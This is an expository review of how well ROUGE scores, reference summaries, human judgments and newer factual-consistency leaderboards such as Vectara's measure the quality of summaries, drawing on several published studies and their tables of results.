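| Pointer-generator with coverage | 39.90 | 143 | 256 | 16 | 11 | 56 | 77.8 |
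| Bottom-Up | 41.19 | 207 | 287 | 75 | 6 | 84 | 68.0 |
| BertSumExtAbs | 41.87 | 165 | 213 | 7 | 3 | 48 | 81.5 |
| BART | 43.28 | 135 | 115 | 2 | 2 | 30 | 89.4 |
| *Extractive* | | | | | | | |
| TextRank | 33.81 | 272 | 309 | 0 | 12 | 61 | 77.1 |
| Lead-3 | 41.63 | 329 | 196 | 0 | 17 | 55 | 82.0 |
| SummaRuNNer | 41.11 | 156 | 193 | 0 | 36 | 39 | 85.4 |
| BertSumExt | 42.69 | 160 | 185 | 0 | 9 | 37 | 86.0 |

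Between the basic network and BART, ROUGE-1 rose by 11.4 points and errors fell from 160 to 30 per 1,000 words. A 56-word summary would therefore go from about nine errors to fewer than two, which would be hard for a reader to miss. The last 3.4 points of the rise also came with a real improvement, as BART made little more than half as many errors per word as the pointer-generator with coverage. The human-written references scored 96.4 by the same method, so BART had closed much of the gap.

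Some techniques reduced specific kinds of error. The pointer-generator's ability to copy words directly from the article cut false statements from 349 to 14. Its coverage mechanism, which tracks the parts of the article already used, cut repetition from 68 to 11. Omissions of key points fell more slowly until BART, which had extra training on ordinary text. Unneeded content hardly changed, with 125 errors for the basic network and 135 for BART, so years of rising scores had not reduced padding for readers.

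Bottom-Up, which passed Lead-3 in 2018, shows how misleading a single leaderboard gain can be. In Huang and colleagues' sample, it scored 1.3 ROUGE-1 points higher than the pointer-generator with coverage, but its summaries contained nearly five times as many false statements. It ranked fifth of the ten systems by ROUGE-1 and ninth by human score. Huang and colleagues blame the fact that it copies only from preselected fragments of the article. The fragments include much of what the reference summary mentions, but lack the context needed to connect them correctly.

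Across all ten systems, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and the human score was 0.78. It fell to 0.46 without the basic network, which was by far the worst on both measures.

BART came first, but extractive systems took the next three places (BertSumExt, SummaRuNNer and Lead-3). The fairest comparison is between BertSumExt and BertSumExtAbs, which use the same network to read the article. The extractive version made 37 errors per 1,000 words and the abstractive one made 48. Extractive systems made no false statements, because they copied whole sentences, and their errors were mostly unneeded content and missing key points. The method probably overrates them, though, because none of its eight error types covers incoherence, to which extracts are especially prone. For example, a copied sentence may begin with "he" when the summary hasn't mentioned anyone.

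### A lower score and better content

Leaderboards usually test a system on the kind of text it was trained on. In *Multi-domain Summarization from Leaderboards to Practice*, Demeter, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) wanted a summariser that would work on many kinds. They trained BART on a mixture of news, scientific papers, biomedical papers, US legislation, government reports and Reddit posts. For comparison, they trained a specialised version for each of the six kinds and tested it on that kind. They also tested the news version, trained on CNN/DailyMail, on all six.

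Three of the researchers then rated summaries of 60 documents, ten of each kind, on scales from 1 to 5. The ROUGE-2 scores in the table are averages over larger test sets. The last column gives the number of documents for which at least two judges thought the system's summary had better content than the human-written one.

| BART trained on | ROUGE-2 | Useful content | Unneeded content (lower is better) | Readability | Better than the reference |
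|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of text as the test | 17.3 | 3.57 | 1.72 | 3.77 | 5 of 60 |
| Mixture | 15.7 | 3.76 | 1.45 | 4.06 | 18 of 60 |
| CNN/DailyMail only | 7.5 | 2.27 | 2.53 | 4.13 | 3 of 60 |

The judges rated the mixed model above the specialists for content and readability, although its ROUGE-2 was 1.6 points lower. The specialists also scored higher on BLEU and BERTScore. A specialist probably gains points by imitating the phrasing and format of its references, which readers may not value. For example, some of the training references had lost their capital letters and paragraph breaks, and the systems reproduced these faults.

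The model trained only on CNN/DailyMail had by far the lowest ROUGE score, and its summaries had by far the least useful content, though they were the most readable. When BART, PEGASUS and T5 were all trained on the mixture, BART had the highest ROUGE score and the judges also rated it best. T5 scored only 0.1 points above PEGASUS, but the judges clearly preferred PEGASUS. They gave T5 2.66 for unneeded content and PEGASUS 1.89, and found that T5 often repeated itself.

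The study is small, and the mixed model and the specialists differ by only 0.19 points in useful content. The judges were also testing their own system. They didn't know which version had written a summary, but they read the reference instead of the source document, so they could have missed false statements. Demeter and colleagues describe the judging as frustrating and often inconsistent. Eight of the mixed model's 18 wins over the reference were on news highlights, which are partly teasers for the full article.

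Bottom-Up's summaries got worse even though its score rose by 1.3 points, and the mixed model's summaries probably got better even though its score fell by 1.6. These are only two cases, and other gains of that size have been real improvements. But both changes are larger than the half-point by which a new system typically beat its predecessor, so it is unwise to trust a typical gain without asking readers.

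### GPT-3 below the baseline

Until 2022, nearly all the leading systems on CNN/DailyMail had learned from its reference summaries. GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, could write a summary when a user simply asked for one. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared a version of GPT-3 with BRIO, then the best system by ROUGE, and with T0, a model trained on many tasks, including summarising articles from both news datasets in the comparison.

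The researchers collected 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from the spring of 2022, too recent for any of the models to have seen in training. They asked GPT-3 to summarise each CNN article in three sentences and each BBC article in one. For each article, three online workers chose the best and worst of the three summaries, with ties allowed. The researchers asked the workers which summaries they would like to see while browsing the web, without defining quality. The ROUGE scores in the table come from a separate test on 500 older articles from each dataset.

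| | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, voted best | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| CNN, voted worst | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| CNN, ROUGE-1 | 38.49 | 35.06 | 31.86 |
| BBC, voted best | 20% | 30% | 57% |
| BBC, voted worst | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| BBC (XSum), ROUGE-1 | 49.66 | 44.20 | 28.78 |

On BBC articles, ROUGE ranked the three systems in the opposite order from the readers. BRIO's ROUGE score was almost 21 points higher than GPT-3's, yet readers voted BRIO's summary the worst of the three for more than half of the articles, often because it contained false or misleading information. The researchers had already replaced BRIO's most obviously broken BBC summaries, about 30% of the total.

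On *Daily Mail* articles, GPT-3's ROUGE-1 was 38.68. Weighting the CNN and *Daily Mail* results by each site's share of the full CNN/DailyMail test set gives GPT-3 a score of about 38.0. That is lower than the score of every system from 2017 onwards in the NLP-progress table that this comparison began with, including Lead-3 and the pointer-generator with coverage.

T0's results suggest that this happened because learning from a dataset's references raises a system's ROUGE scores on that dataset, whether or not people like the summaries. T0 scored higher than GPT-3 on three sets of articles whose references had been included in its training. On Newsroom, which was not in T0's training data, GPT-3 scored higher, by 27.44 to 25.64. The usual rule about large gaps failed for the same reason. Gaps of five points or more had been reliable among systems that all learned from the same references,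 but as far as the researchers knew, GPT-3 had not learned from them.

All three readers agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles, and for more than 60% of the CNN articles at least one reader chose BRIO. GPT-3's CNN summaries were also longer, at about 68 words against 58, and people tend to find longer summaries more informative. Still, GPT-3 had a statistically significant lead of at least 20 percentage points on both sets of articles, so Goyal and colleagues were right to conclude that ROUGE could not compare the two kinds of system.

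### Newer language models

More recent studies address only parts of this question. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, a 2025 comparison on the news dataset XL-Sum, found the reverse of Goyal and colleagues' result. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest average ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, well above those of smaller fine-tuned models. ROUGE therefore doesn't always penalise large language models. The advantage of fine-tuning probably depends on how closely a model's training references resemble the test references, as it did for T0 and for Demeter and colleagues' specialists.

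The largest recent human study, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), compared five language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human writers. The material was much harder than a news article: Chinese novels, scientific papers, groups of news stories, recorded talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 samples, three online workers ranked the five model summaries and the dataset's human-written one without knowing which was which.

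The human summaries won between 66% and 90% of the comparisons with each model. They were more informative and more faithful to the source, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but less coherent than GPT's and Claude's. The models might have seen some of the published references in training, so the researchers also had people write 120 new summaries. With these, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew slightly on every dataset.

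Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overrated language models because asking readers to pick only the best summary rewards fluency. This may explain part of GPT-3's success with Goyal and colleagues' readers, who voted this way. But Liu and colleagues' own win rates also come from overall rankings, and those favoured the human writers, so the kinds of document and reference must matter too. In contrast, *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people preferred language models' news summaries to those of freelance writers up to 84% of the time. It therefore uses model-written summaries as its references.

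None of this repeats the 2022 experiment. Liu and colleagues did not include fine-tuned systems such as BRIO, the CNN/DailyMail dataset, or ROUGE in their evaluation. The closest test of ROUGE on newer models is still Casola and colleagues' small comparison of four models from 2024.

### Doctors correcting notes

Only a test on a real task, not a reader's preference, can show that a summary is useful. Such tests are rare, which *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) attributes to their cost.

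In *Why is ROUGE so popular?*, Reiter writes that he knows of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts real-world usefulness. He describes a student whose summaries had good ROUGE scores but were all deeply flawed, with many invented details. The student found this hard to accept because every summarisation paper he had read used ROUGE. Reiter thinks a metric should correlate with high-quality human evaluation at 0.7 or higher, and ideally at 0.85. He also cites an early test by Dorr, Monz and colleagues (2005), *A methodology for extrinsic evaluation of text summarization*, in which people decided from a summary whether a document was relevant, and each decision was checked against the same person's decision after reading the whole document. By Reiter's account, ROUGE did not correlate well with usefulness in that test.

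His main evidence is a study he co-wrote, *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022). Doctors have to write a note after every consultation, and a system that summarised the conversation could save them time if its notes needed little correction. In the study, five family doctors listened to recordings of 57 mock consultations and corrected five notes for each, four from BART-based systems and one written by the doctor who had held the consultation. The researchers timed every correction and had the doctors list the errors.

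Checking and correcting a generated note took 136 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for a human-written one. Generated notes averaged 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions, while notes written by doctors averaged 1.3 and 3.9. Editing time had a correlation of 0.83 with the total number of errors, so it is a reasonable measure of a note's practical value.

ROUGE tracked editing time much less well. With the consulting doctor's note as the reference, the seven versions of ROUGE had correlations with editing time of 0.33 to 0.41. Counting the sentences in the note gave 0.41, and BERTScore gave 0.50. The best result, 0.55, came from Levenshtein distance, a metric from the 1960s that counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another and takes no account of what words mean.

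Levenshtein distance may have an advantage here because the task was also to turn one text into another by editing. These correlations are all for individual notes, and a leaderboard's averages over many notes would probably correlate more strongly. When Moramarco and colleagues used the doctors' corrected versions as references, the correlation rose to 0.65 for ROUGE-2 and 0.78 for Levenshtein distance. But that comparison is partly circular, since a note that needs few corrections will closely resemble its corrected version.

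### Answering questions from a summary

The results of a broader experiment are more favourable to ROUGE than Reiter's assessment. In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) tested summaries from eight systems on three tasks. Graduate students answered questions about CNN/DailyMail articles, assigned topic labels to *New York Times* articles, and rated how similar two news stories were. Some worked from the full article and others from a summary, and nobody saw two versions of the same text. The researchers kept the summaries to similar lengths.

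The table covers some of the systems. The question score measures the word overlap between the students' answers and the correct answers to questions based on the full article. The similarity score is the average squared error, so lower is better.

| Text that the students read | Questions (F1) | Topic labels (% correct) | Similarity (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 68.0 | 88.3 | 0.91 |
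| Human-written summary | 37.5 | 91.3 | 0.77 |
| BRIO | 40.4 | 90.0 | 0.76 |
| PEGASUS | 36.6 | 89.0 | 0.98 |
| BART | 32.0 | 89.6 | 0.98 |
| First sentences of the article | 33.4 | 87.7 | 1.43 |
| GPT-3 | 28.6 | 90.4 | 0.85 |

Summaries cut the time spent on every task by 40% to 60%. The students labelled topics about as well with a summary as with the full article, but they answered questions far worse because the summaries left out most of the answers.

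ROUGE was an excellent guide to which systems were most useful for answering questions. Its correlations with the students' results ranged from 0.87 to 0.99 across the eight systems, well above Reiter's threshold. This held even for questions written from the full article, where matching the reference did not directly help. A summary that contains the names, dates and numbers from an article helps readers answer more questions, and it probably also shares more words with the reference.

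ROUGE correlated much more weakly with results on the other tasks, at between 0.10 and 0.56. For topic labels, there was little to predict, since the best and worst systems were less than three percentage points apart. Similarity ratings varied widely between systems, so the weak correlation there is a failing of the metric. All these figures are rough because they come from only eight systems.

Huang and colleagues' study ended with BART, so BRIO's results also add evidence about a later large gain. BRIO scores 3.6 ROUGE-1 points higher than BART on NLP-progress. In this experiment, the students answered questions better and judged similarity more accurately with BRIO's summaries, but topic labelling barely changed. PEGASUS and BART, which have almost equal leaderboard scores, each did better on one task and tied on the third.

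GPT-3's results complicate the claim that the ranking failed to reflect the largest improvement of the period. GPT-3 was the best of the eight systems for topic labels but second to last for questions, which Pu and colleagues attribute to its more general style. Its summary of a story about a missing pensioner explained what had happened in one clear sentence, but left out his name and age and the dates, which BRIO's summary included. Someone browsing the news may well prefer GPT-3's version, as most of Goyal and colleagues' readers did, and the leaderboard did not reflect that improvement at all. But BRIO, which ranked first by ROUGE, would have been more useful to someone who needed the details.

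## Are the reference summaries and human judgments reliable enough to test against?

Researchers test ROUGE by scoring summaries against human-written references and comparing the scores with human judgments. Poor references will make even a sound metric disagree with sensible judges. It can also look useless if the judges are careless or answer a different question.

### Faults in the references

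The references in CNN/DailyMail are highlights scraped from two websites. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) found obvious faults, such as leftover web code and links to other stories, in 4.19% of the test set, or about 480 articles. One reference about the footballer Michael Carrick ends with "READ : Carrick and Man United team-mates enjoy second Christmas party". A summary that matched the rest of that reference word for word would score only about 85 on ROUGE-1. But a stray link lowers every system's score in much the same way, so it has little effect on a ranking.

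The choice of content matters more. In another experiment, five people summarised each of 100 articles and highlighted the sentences they had drawn on. The articles averaged 16.6 sentences, and the published totals imply that each person highlighted about 1.6 of them. When one person had highlighted a sentence, a second person had also highlighted it only about 23% of the time, compared with 10% if they had picked at random. This rose to about 45% when the writers had to answer three set questions about the article. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the task, which didn't specify what readers wanted to know. ROUGE compares a summary with a single CNN/DailyMail reference, which reflects only one possible choice of content.

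News also has a predictable layout. When Kryściński and colleagues had people mark the most important sentences in 100 articles, nearly 60% of the selections were in the first third, so favouring the opening is partly right for a news summariser. But the summaries from all 13 systems they examined resembled the opening far more than the references. The pointer-generator's summaries, for example, scored 39.5 on ROUGE-1 against the references and 58.2 against the first three sentences. A system can score well by learning where journalists put the main points, which would not help it summarise a novel or a contract.

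### Systems that readers prefer to the references

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers rate both the reference summaries and the systems' summaries for 100 articles from each of two datasets. "Faithful" in the table is the share of ratings in which a worker judged the summary consistent with its article. The other ratings are out of 5. The GPT-3 model is a version OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

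| Summary | CNN/DailyMail: faithful | Coherence | Relevance | XSum: faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| PEGASUS | 97% | 3.93 | 4.38 | 57% | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| BRIO | 94% | 3.94 | 4.40 | 58% | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |

The references came last in every column. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers had also preferred Lead-3 to the CNN/DailyMail references. The same references did rank above every system in Huang and colleagues' error count, but that count had no category for incoherence. Incoherence is the references' main weakness, because editors wrote them as separate bullet points to go beside an article, not as a paragraph to replace it.

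XSum's references have a different problem, which is that they can contain facts missing from the text that systems summarise. Each reference was originally the first sentence of a BBC article, and the dataset removes that sentence from the source, along with any fact that appeared only there. For example, the reference might be "three people have died in a fire at a leeds hotel" when the remaining text doesn't give the number of deaths. The table compares three possible summaries for this example.

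| Summary | Supported by the remaining text | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| several people have died in a fire at a leeds hotel | yes | 90.9 |
| five people have died in a fire at a leeds hotel | no | 90.9 |
| three people have died in a fire at a leeds hotel | no | 100 |

When a reference summary includes a number that isn't in the article, a system that guesses the number correctly gets a higher score, and a wrong guess doesn't lower it. A system trained on such references also learns to guess. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-3 five XSum references as examples, the share of its summaries that raters found faithful to the article fell from 97% to 77%.

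To provide better references, six freelance writers summarised 50 articles from each dataset, writing about 50 words and earning $4 per article. Crowd workers rated these summaries far above the original references and about level with GPT-3's. Six judges then compared 100 pairs of freelance and GPT-3 summaries of nearly equal length. Overall, they preferred each equally often.

Earlier studies that used weak references to represent human writing therefore made people look like worse writers than they are. Fine-tuned systems such as BRIO may also have lost to GPT-3 partly because they had learned from weak references, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

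The new summaries also changed how well ROUGE agreed with human ratings. On XSum, the tau between systems' ROUGE-L scores and their faithfulness ratings was −0.27 with the original references, but the correlation became clearly positive with the freelance summaries as references. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L already had a tau of 0.72 with relevance, although it still wrongly scored fine-tuned systems above language models.

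### How well judges agree

Researchers often measure agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement among judges and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

In the comparison of freelance and GPT-3 summaries, agreement between judges (alpha) was 0.32 when they decided which summary contained more facts, but only 0.07 when they chose the better one overall. Each judge consistently favoured either the freelance or the GPT-3 summaries, so careless judging probably doesn't explain the disagreement. One judge had also written some of the freelance summaries and paraphrased heavily in them, yet chose GPT-3's summaries, which copied more text, 57% of the time. An even split between two systems can therefore come from judges with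 strong but opposite preferences.

Carelessness is a problem in some human evaluations. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes a study in which 124 crowd workers looked for errors in short highlights of longer descriptions. The researchers ran three pilot studies, recruited only native English speakers with good records, and paid a bonus for passing two attention checks, but only 24% passed. Many workers marked correct statements as errors, probably because they couldn't find the supporting passage quickly.

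Crowd workers' ratings can also be unrelated to experts' ratings. In SummEval, the correlation between the two was close to zero, so later studies use the expert ratings. This weakens one of the best-known results against ROUGE. Kryściński and colleagues had ordinary English speakers rate summaries from 13 systems and found correlations with ROUGE of only 0.03 to 0.08. If those ratings don't track expert opinion either, the low correlations are weak evidence about ROUGE's quality.

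### Repeating human evaluations

A direct way to test a human evaluation is to have another laboratory repeat it. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report two repeats of a 2021 study in which four people rated how informative meeting summaries were, from 1 to 5. Average ratings for the seven sets of summaries had a correlation with the original ratings of 0.99 at one laboratory and 0.01 at the other. The human-written summaries averaged 4.70 in the original study, and 4.60 and 2.40 in the repeats. The ratings covered only ten summaries per system.

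*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes a more successful attempt to repeat a human evaluation. The original study tested systems that summarise a text in another language, and seven judges picked the most and least informative of four summaries. A system's score was the share of times judges picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst. The three systems and the human-written reference originally scored 0.06, −0.13, −0.18 and 0.26, and in the repeat 0.08, −0.13, −0.19 and 0.25.

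A third study had found that people preferred MemSum, an extractive system, to NeuSum. One laboratory that repeated the comparison got the same order, and another got the reverse by a small margin. The organisers then had language models do the same comparison, and their ranking matched the original. But the models' average ranks for the two systems were 1.33 and 1.35, and a random ranking of two systems would match the original half the time. The simplest explanation is that the difference was too small for four judges to settle.

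The organisers measure the spread of repeated scores on a scale where 0 means identical results, up to about 10 is good and above about 30 is poor. Over three years of repeats, evaluations averaged 16.35 when judges compared systems directly and 23.06 when they rated each output separately. Results also tended to be steadier with more judges and fewer possible answers. These features often occurred together, so we can't isolate the benefit of direct comparison from these figures. Judges' tastes also still differ when they compare systems directly, as the alpha of 0.07 for GPT-3 and the freelancers shows.

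Ratings can shift without changing the ranking. When another laboratory repeated a readability study of three sources of questions and answers, all three scores fell by 0.57 to 0.94 points out of 5, but their order stayed the same. Uniformly stricter judges are therefore not a problem for a leaderboard, provided it never mixes scores from different groups of judges.

Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* that two repeats of a human evaluation may differ because they used different judges or texts, or because one team worked badly. Published papers seldom give enough information to tell which. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* checked 284 papers for 20 details of their human evaluations, and the median paper reported seven. Only about half described the instructions to judges, 46% reported agreement between judges, and none calculated beforehand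 how many judgments they needed. The audit was lenient, giving credit for any information at all. It also relied on human judgments, and in a trial on five papers its annotators matched the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance.

### One fact at a time

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, tried to make human evaluation more reliable by asking simpler questions. For their dataset, RoSE, they broke each reference into atomic content units, which are single facts that need no further splitting. The researchers wrote the units themselves, in about 150 hours of work. Crowd workers then marked which units each system's summary conveyed. If $A$ is the set of units for a reference and $A_s$ is the set that summary *s* conveys, the score is:

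$$f = \frac{|A_s|}{|A|}$$

Long summaries have an advantage here, because extra text can only add matches. A second version therefore lowers the score of any summary longer than the reference *r*:

$$\tilde f = f\cdot e^{\min\left(0,\;\frac{1-|s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)}$$

This α, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers chose 2 for CNN/DailyMail, which made the score nearly independent of length. At that value, a 70-word summary with a 55-word reference keeps 87% of its score.

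RoSE contains 22,000 scored summaries from three datasets, including summaries by 12 systems of 500 CNN/DailyMail test articles. Its annotator agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for REALSumm, which used a similar method, and 0.49 for SummEval's crowd workers. Crowd workers can evidently be consistent when the question is narrow, though they can still agree on a wrong answer.

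One reference summary describes a football match in which Arsenal's goalkeeper collided with Chelsea's Oscar. It was split into nine units, such as "Oscar is Brazilian" and "Didier Drogba replaced Oscar". BRIO's summary included seven of them and GPT-3's included three. GPT-3's summary left out Oscar's nationality and his substitution at half-time, but reported that television pundits thought Chelsea should have had a penalty. This detail got no credit because it wasn't in the reference. Workers who read the article still rated GPT-3's summary higher, at 4.00 out of 5 compared with 3.33 for BRIO's.

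The same thing happened across 100 articles. Liu and colleagues had workers from the same pool rate summaries in three other ways: without seeing the article, by how well they covered the article's key points, and by how similar their content was to the reference. Some of the researchers had developed BRIO, but crowd workers did the rating.

| Summary | Rating without the article | Coverage of the article | Similarity to the reference | Share of units | Words |
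|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 26.8% | 70 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 36.7% | 70 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 42.9% | 66 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 29.5% | 62 |
| Reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – | 55 |

GPT-3 ranks first in the two columns where workers didn't see the reference. In the two where they did, BRIO ranks first and GPT-3 last. Unlike GPT-3, BRIO had learned from CNN/DailyMail references which facts the editors tend to choose. Goyal and colleagues' readers, who preferred GPT-3 on CNN articles, were asked a question like those in the first two columns.

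The first two columns are also suspiciously similar. Across the 12 fine-tuned systems in RoSE, ratings made without the article had a correlation of 0.93 with ratings of how well a summary covered it. Both also correlated with summary length (0.83 and 0.88). In a small check on four workers, a worker's coverage ratings were closer to their own ratings made without the article (0.40) than to other workers' coverage ratings (0.19). Liu and colleagues conclude that people may judge a summary largely by general preferences, including one for longer text. They warn that language models trained on human preferences could learn to satisfy those preferences instead of summarising well.

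Part of this has a more innocent explanation. Longer summaries usually do contain more of the important content. The correlation between length and the unadjusted share of units, calculated from the published figures for the 12 systems, is about 0.76. A clear, informative summary should also look good to someone before and after they read the article. The results are a good reason to report length and to doubt broad ratings, but they don't prove that workers ignored the articles.

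How good ROUGE looks depends almost entirely on which question the judges answered. The next table gives the system-level tau for the 12 systems, using the F1 version of each ROUGE score, and includes CHRF for comparison.

| What people judged | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | CHRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary without the article | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.58 |
| Coverage of the article | −0.21 | −0.15 | −0.21 | 0.42 |
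| Similarity to the reference | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Units, adjusted for length | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

ROUGE-1 ranked about 92% of pairs the same way as people who compared summaries with the reference, but only about 39% the same way as people who read the article. A researcher could report either figure as the result of a careful human evaluation.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

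When ROUGE and human judges disagree, the cause may be the metric, the reference summary, the question the judges were asked, or too few ratings. A study can check for each of these.

| Possible cause | Check | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few ratings | Resample the articles and judges many times and recompute the human ranking | The human ranking keeps changing |
| Unclear question | Give judges some items twice, and try a narrower question | Judges contradict themselves, or agree much better on the narrower question |
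| Poor reference | Have judges rate the references unlabelled among the systems' summaries, then rescore with better references | The references rate badly, and the metric agrees better with the new ones |
| Poor metric | Have people compare each summary with the same reference the metric uses | People agree with one another but not with the metric |

The number of ratings is the first thing to check, since an unstable human ranking can't show that any metric is wrong. The usual sample of 50 to 100 articles is too small to rank systems with similar scores reliably. But when judges are each consistent and disagree because their tastes differ, like those who compared GPT-3 with the freelancers, more ratings would only measure the disagreement more precisely.

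By these checks, XSum's negative correlation for faithfulness was largely due to its references. The failure on medical reviews in Wang and colleagues' study was more likely due to the metric, because their annotators judged the summaries against the same references that ROUGE used.

### Which criticisms of ROUGE survive

The claim that ROUGE can't detect false statements still holds, because it follows from the formula and not from anyone's ratings. The evidence that systems can raise their ROUGE scores while making their summaries much less readable also holds. The drop in readability that Scialom and colleagues found was far larger than the usual disagreement between judges, and anyone can see the fault in the fragments that Paulus and colleagues printed.

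RoSE, whose judgments are more consistent than those in earlier studies, also supports the warning about small gains. Liu and colleagues sorted the 66 pairs of CNN/DailyMail systems by the gap in their unit scores and split them into six equal groups. ROUGE-1 recall ordered six of the 11 closest pairs correctly, nine of the next 11, and all of the other 44. Eleven pairs is a small sample, but the result matches Deutsch and colleagues' finding for systems half a point apart.

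For fine-tuned news systems, ROUGE is a good measure of how much of the reference's content a summary contains, so the broader claim that it is a poor measure of content is too strong. On CNN/DailyMail, however, the reference's content is often not what readers want.

This also changes the explanation for GPT-3's low ROUGE scores. People who compared its summaries with the references also ranked it below BRIO, BART and T0, so even a metric that accounted for every paraphrase could have ranked it last. Better references would help, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that even good ones should define the right answer, now that readers like some models' summaries as much as those of paid writers. They suggest testing summaries for particular uses, where readers' needs are clearer.

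## Do leaderboards based on model judges, votes or factual checks avoid the problem?

Newer leaderboards mostly don't use reference summaries. Their organisers check each summary against its source, ask a language model for a score, or count people's votes. These methods avoid ROUGE's dependence on one editor's choice of facts and words, but each leaves out part of what readers want, so a developer can raise the score without improving the summaries.

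### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) ranks language models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations, meaning statements that the source contradicts or doesn't support. Vectara sells software that answers questions from a customer's documents, where such statements are a serious fault. The company asks each model to summarise a set of articles. A classifier called HHEM then compares every summary with its article and produces a number from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the model's rank depends on its hallucination rate:

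$$H = \frac{\text{summaries with an HHEM score below 0.5}}{\text{articles that the model summarised}}$$

This leaderboard's hallucination rate depends on the source article, which corrects ROUGE's most basic fault. But the formula doesn't reward a summary for containing the important points or for reading well. A system that copies sentences from the article makes almost no unsupported statements, so its hallucination rate should be close to zero. Lead-3, which only returns an article's first three sentences, would probably rank near the top.

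Vectara agrees in its FAQ that a copying system would "absolutely" get a perfect score. The company says that it measures factual consistency, not the quality of summaries, and advises against using the score alone. It also argues that the listed models are general-purpose, and that a model which merely copied would do badly at everything else people want from it. That argument reasonably addresses wholesale copying, but it is weaker for a model that stays slightly closer to the source's wording than readers would like, because this need not harm the model's other abilities.

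The original test had 1,000 short documents, mostly from CNN/DailyMail. Vectara calculated hallucination rates from the 831 that every model had summarised, so a model could not gain by refusing difficult ones. By April 2025, 23 models had rates of 2.0% or less. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest, at 0.7%. The next two models were 0.1 percentage points higher, a difference of about one document.

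In late 2025, Vectara replaced the documents with a private set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. The rates rose and varied more between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Several of the strongest models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, were above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%.

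The new instructions limit each summary to 20% of the article's length, which rules out returning the whole text but still allows copying a few sentences. Lead-3's summaries, for example, average 85 words on CNN/DailyMail, about 11% of a typical article. Vectara also publishes each model's average summary length, so readers can see whether a low rate comes from writing very little.

Refusals are harder to deal with. The new rate covers only the articles that each model summarised, so different models can now be scored on different articles. Suppose a model hallucinates on 10% of all the articles, then starts refusing the riskiest 5%, half of which it would have got wrong. Its rate falls to 7.5/95, or 7.9%, although its remaining summaries are exactly the same. Vectara therefore publishes an answer rate, and its chart of the top 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the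 time, a threshold the model in this example would just meet.

### Testing the checkers

A factual leaderboard also depends on how well its checker works. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested HHEM and other checkers on four datasets in which people had marked hallucinations. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara, so they were partly testing their own product. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of hallucinated summaries that a checker catches and the percentage of sound ones that it passes. Guessing would give 50%.

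| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o, asked to reason step by step | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

The AggreFact summaries come from older systems such as BART and PEGASUS, while the other datasets contain summaries by large language models. HHEM did best on the older systems' summaries and hardly better than guessing on FaithBench. However, FaithBench uses articles chosen because checkers, including HHEM, had disagreed on them, so its figures understate normal performance. HHEM also reached 66.7% on FaithBench when another model first split each summary into separate claims. Tamber and colleagues tested the free version of HHEM, whereas the new leaderboard uses a commercial one.

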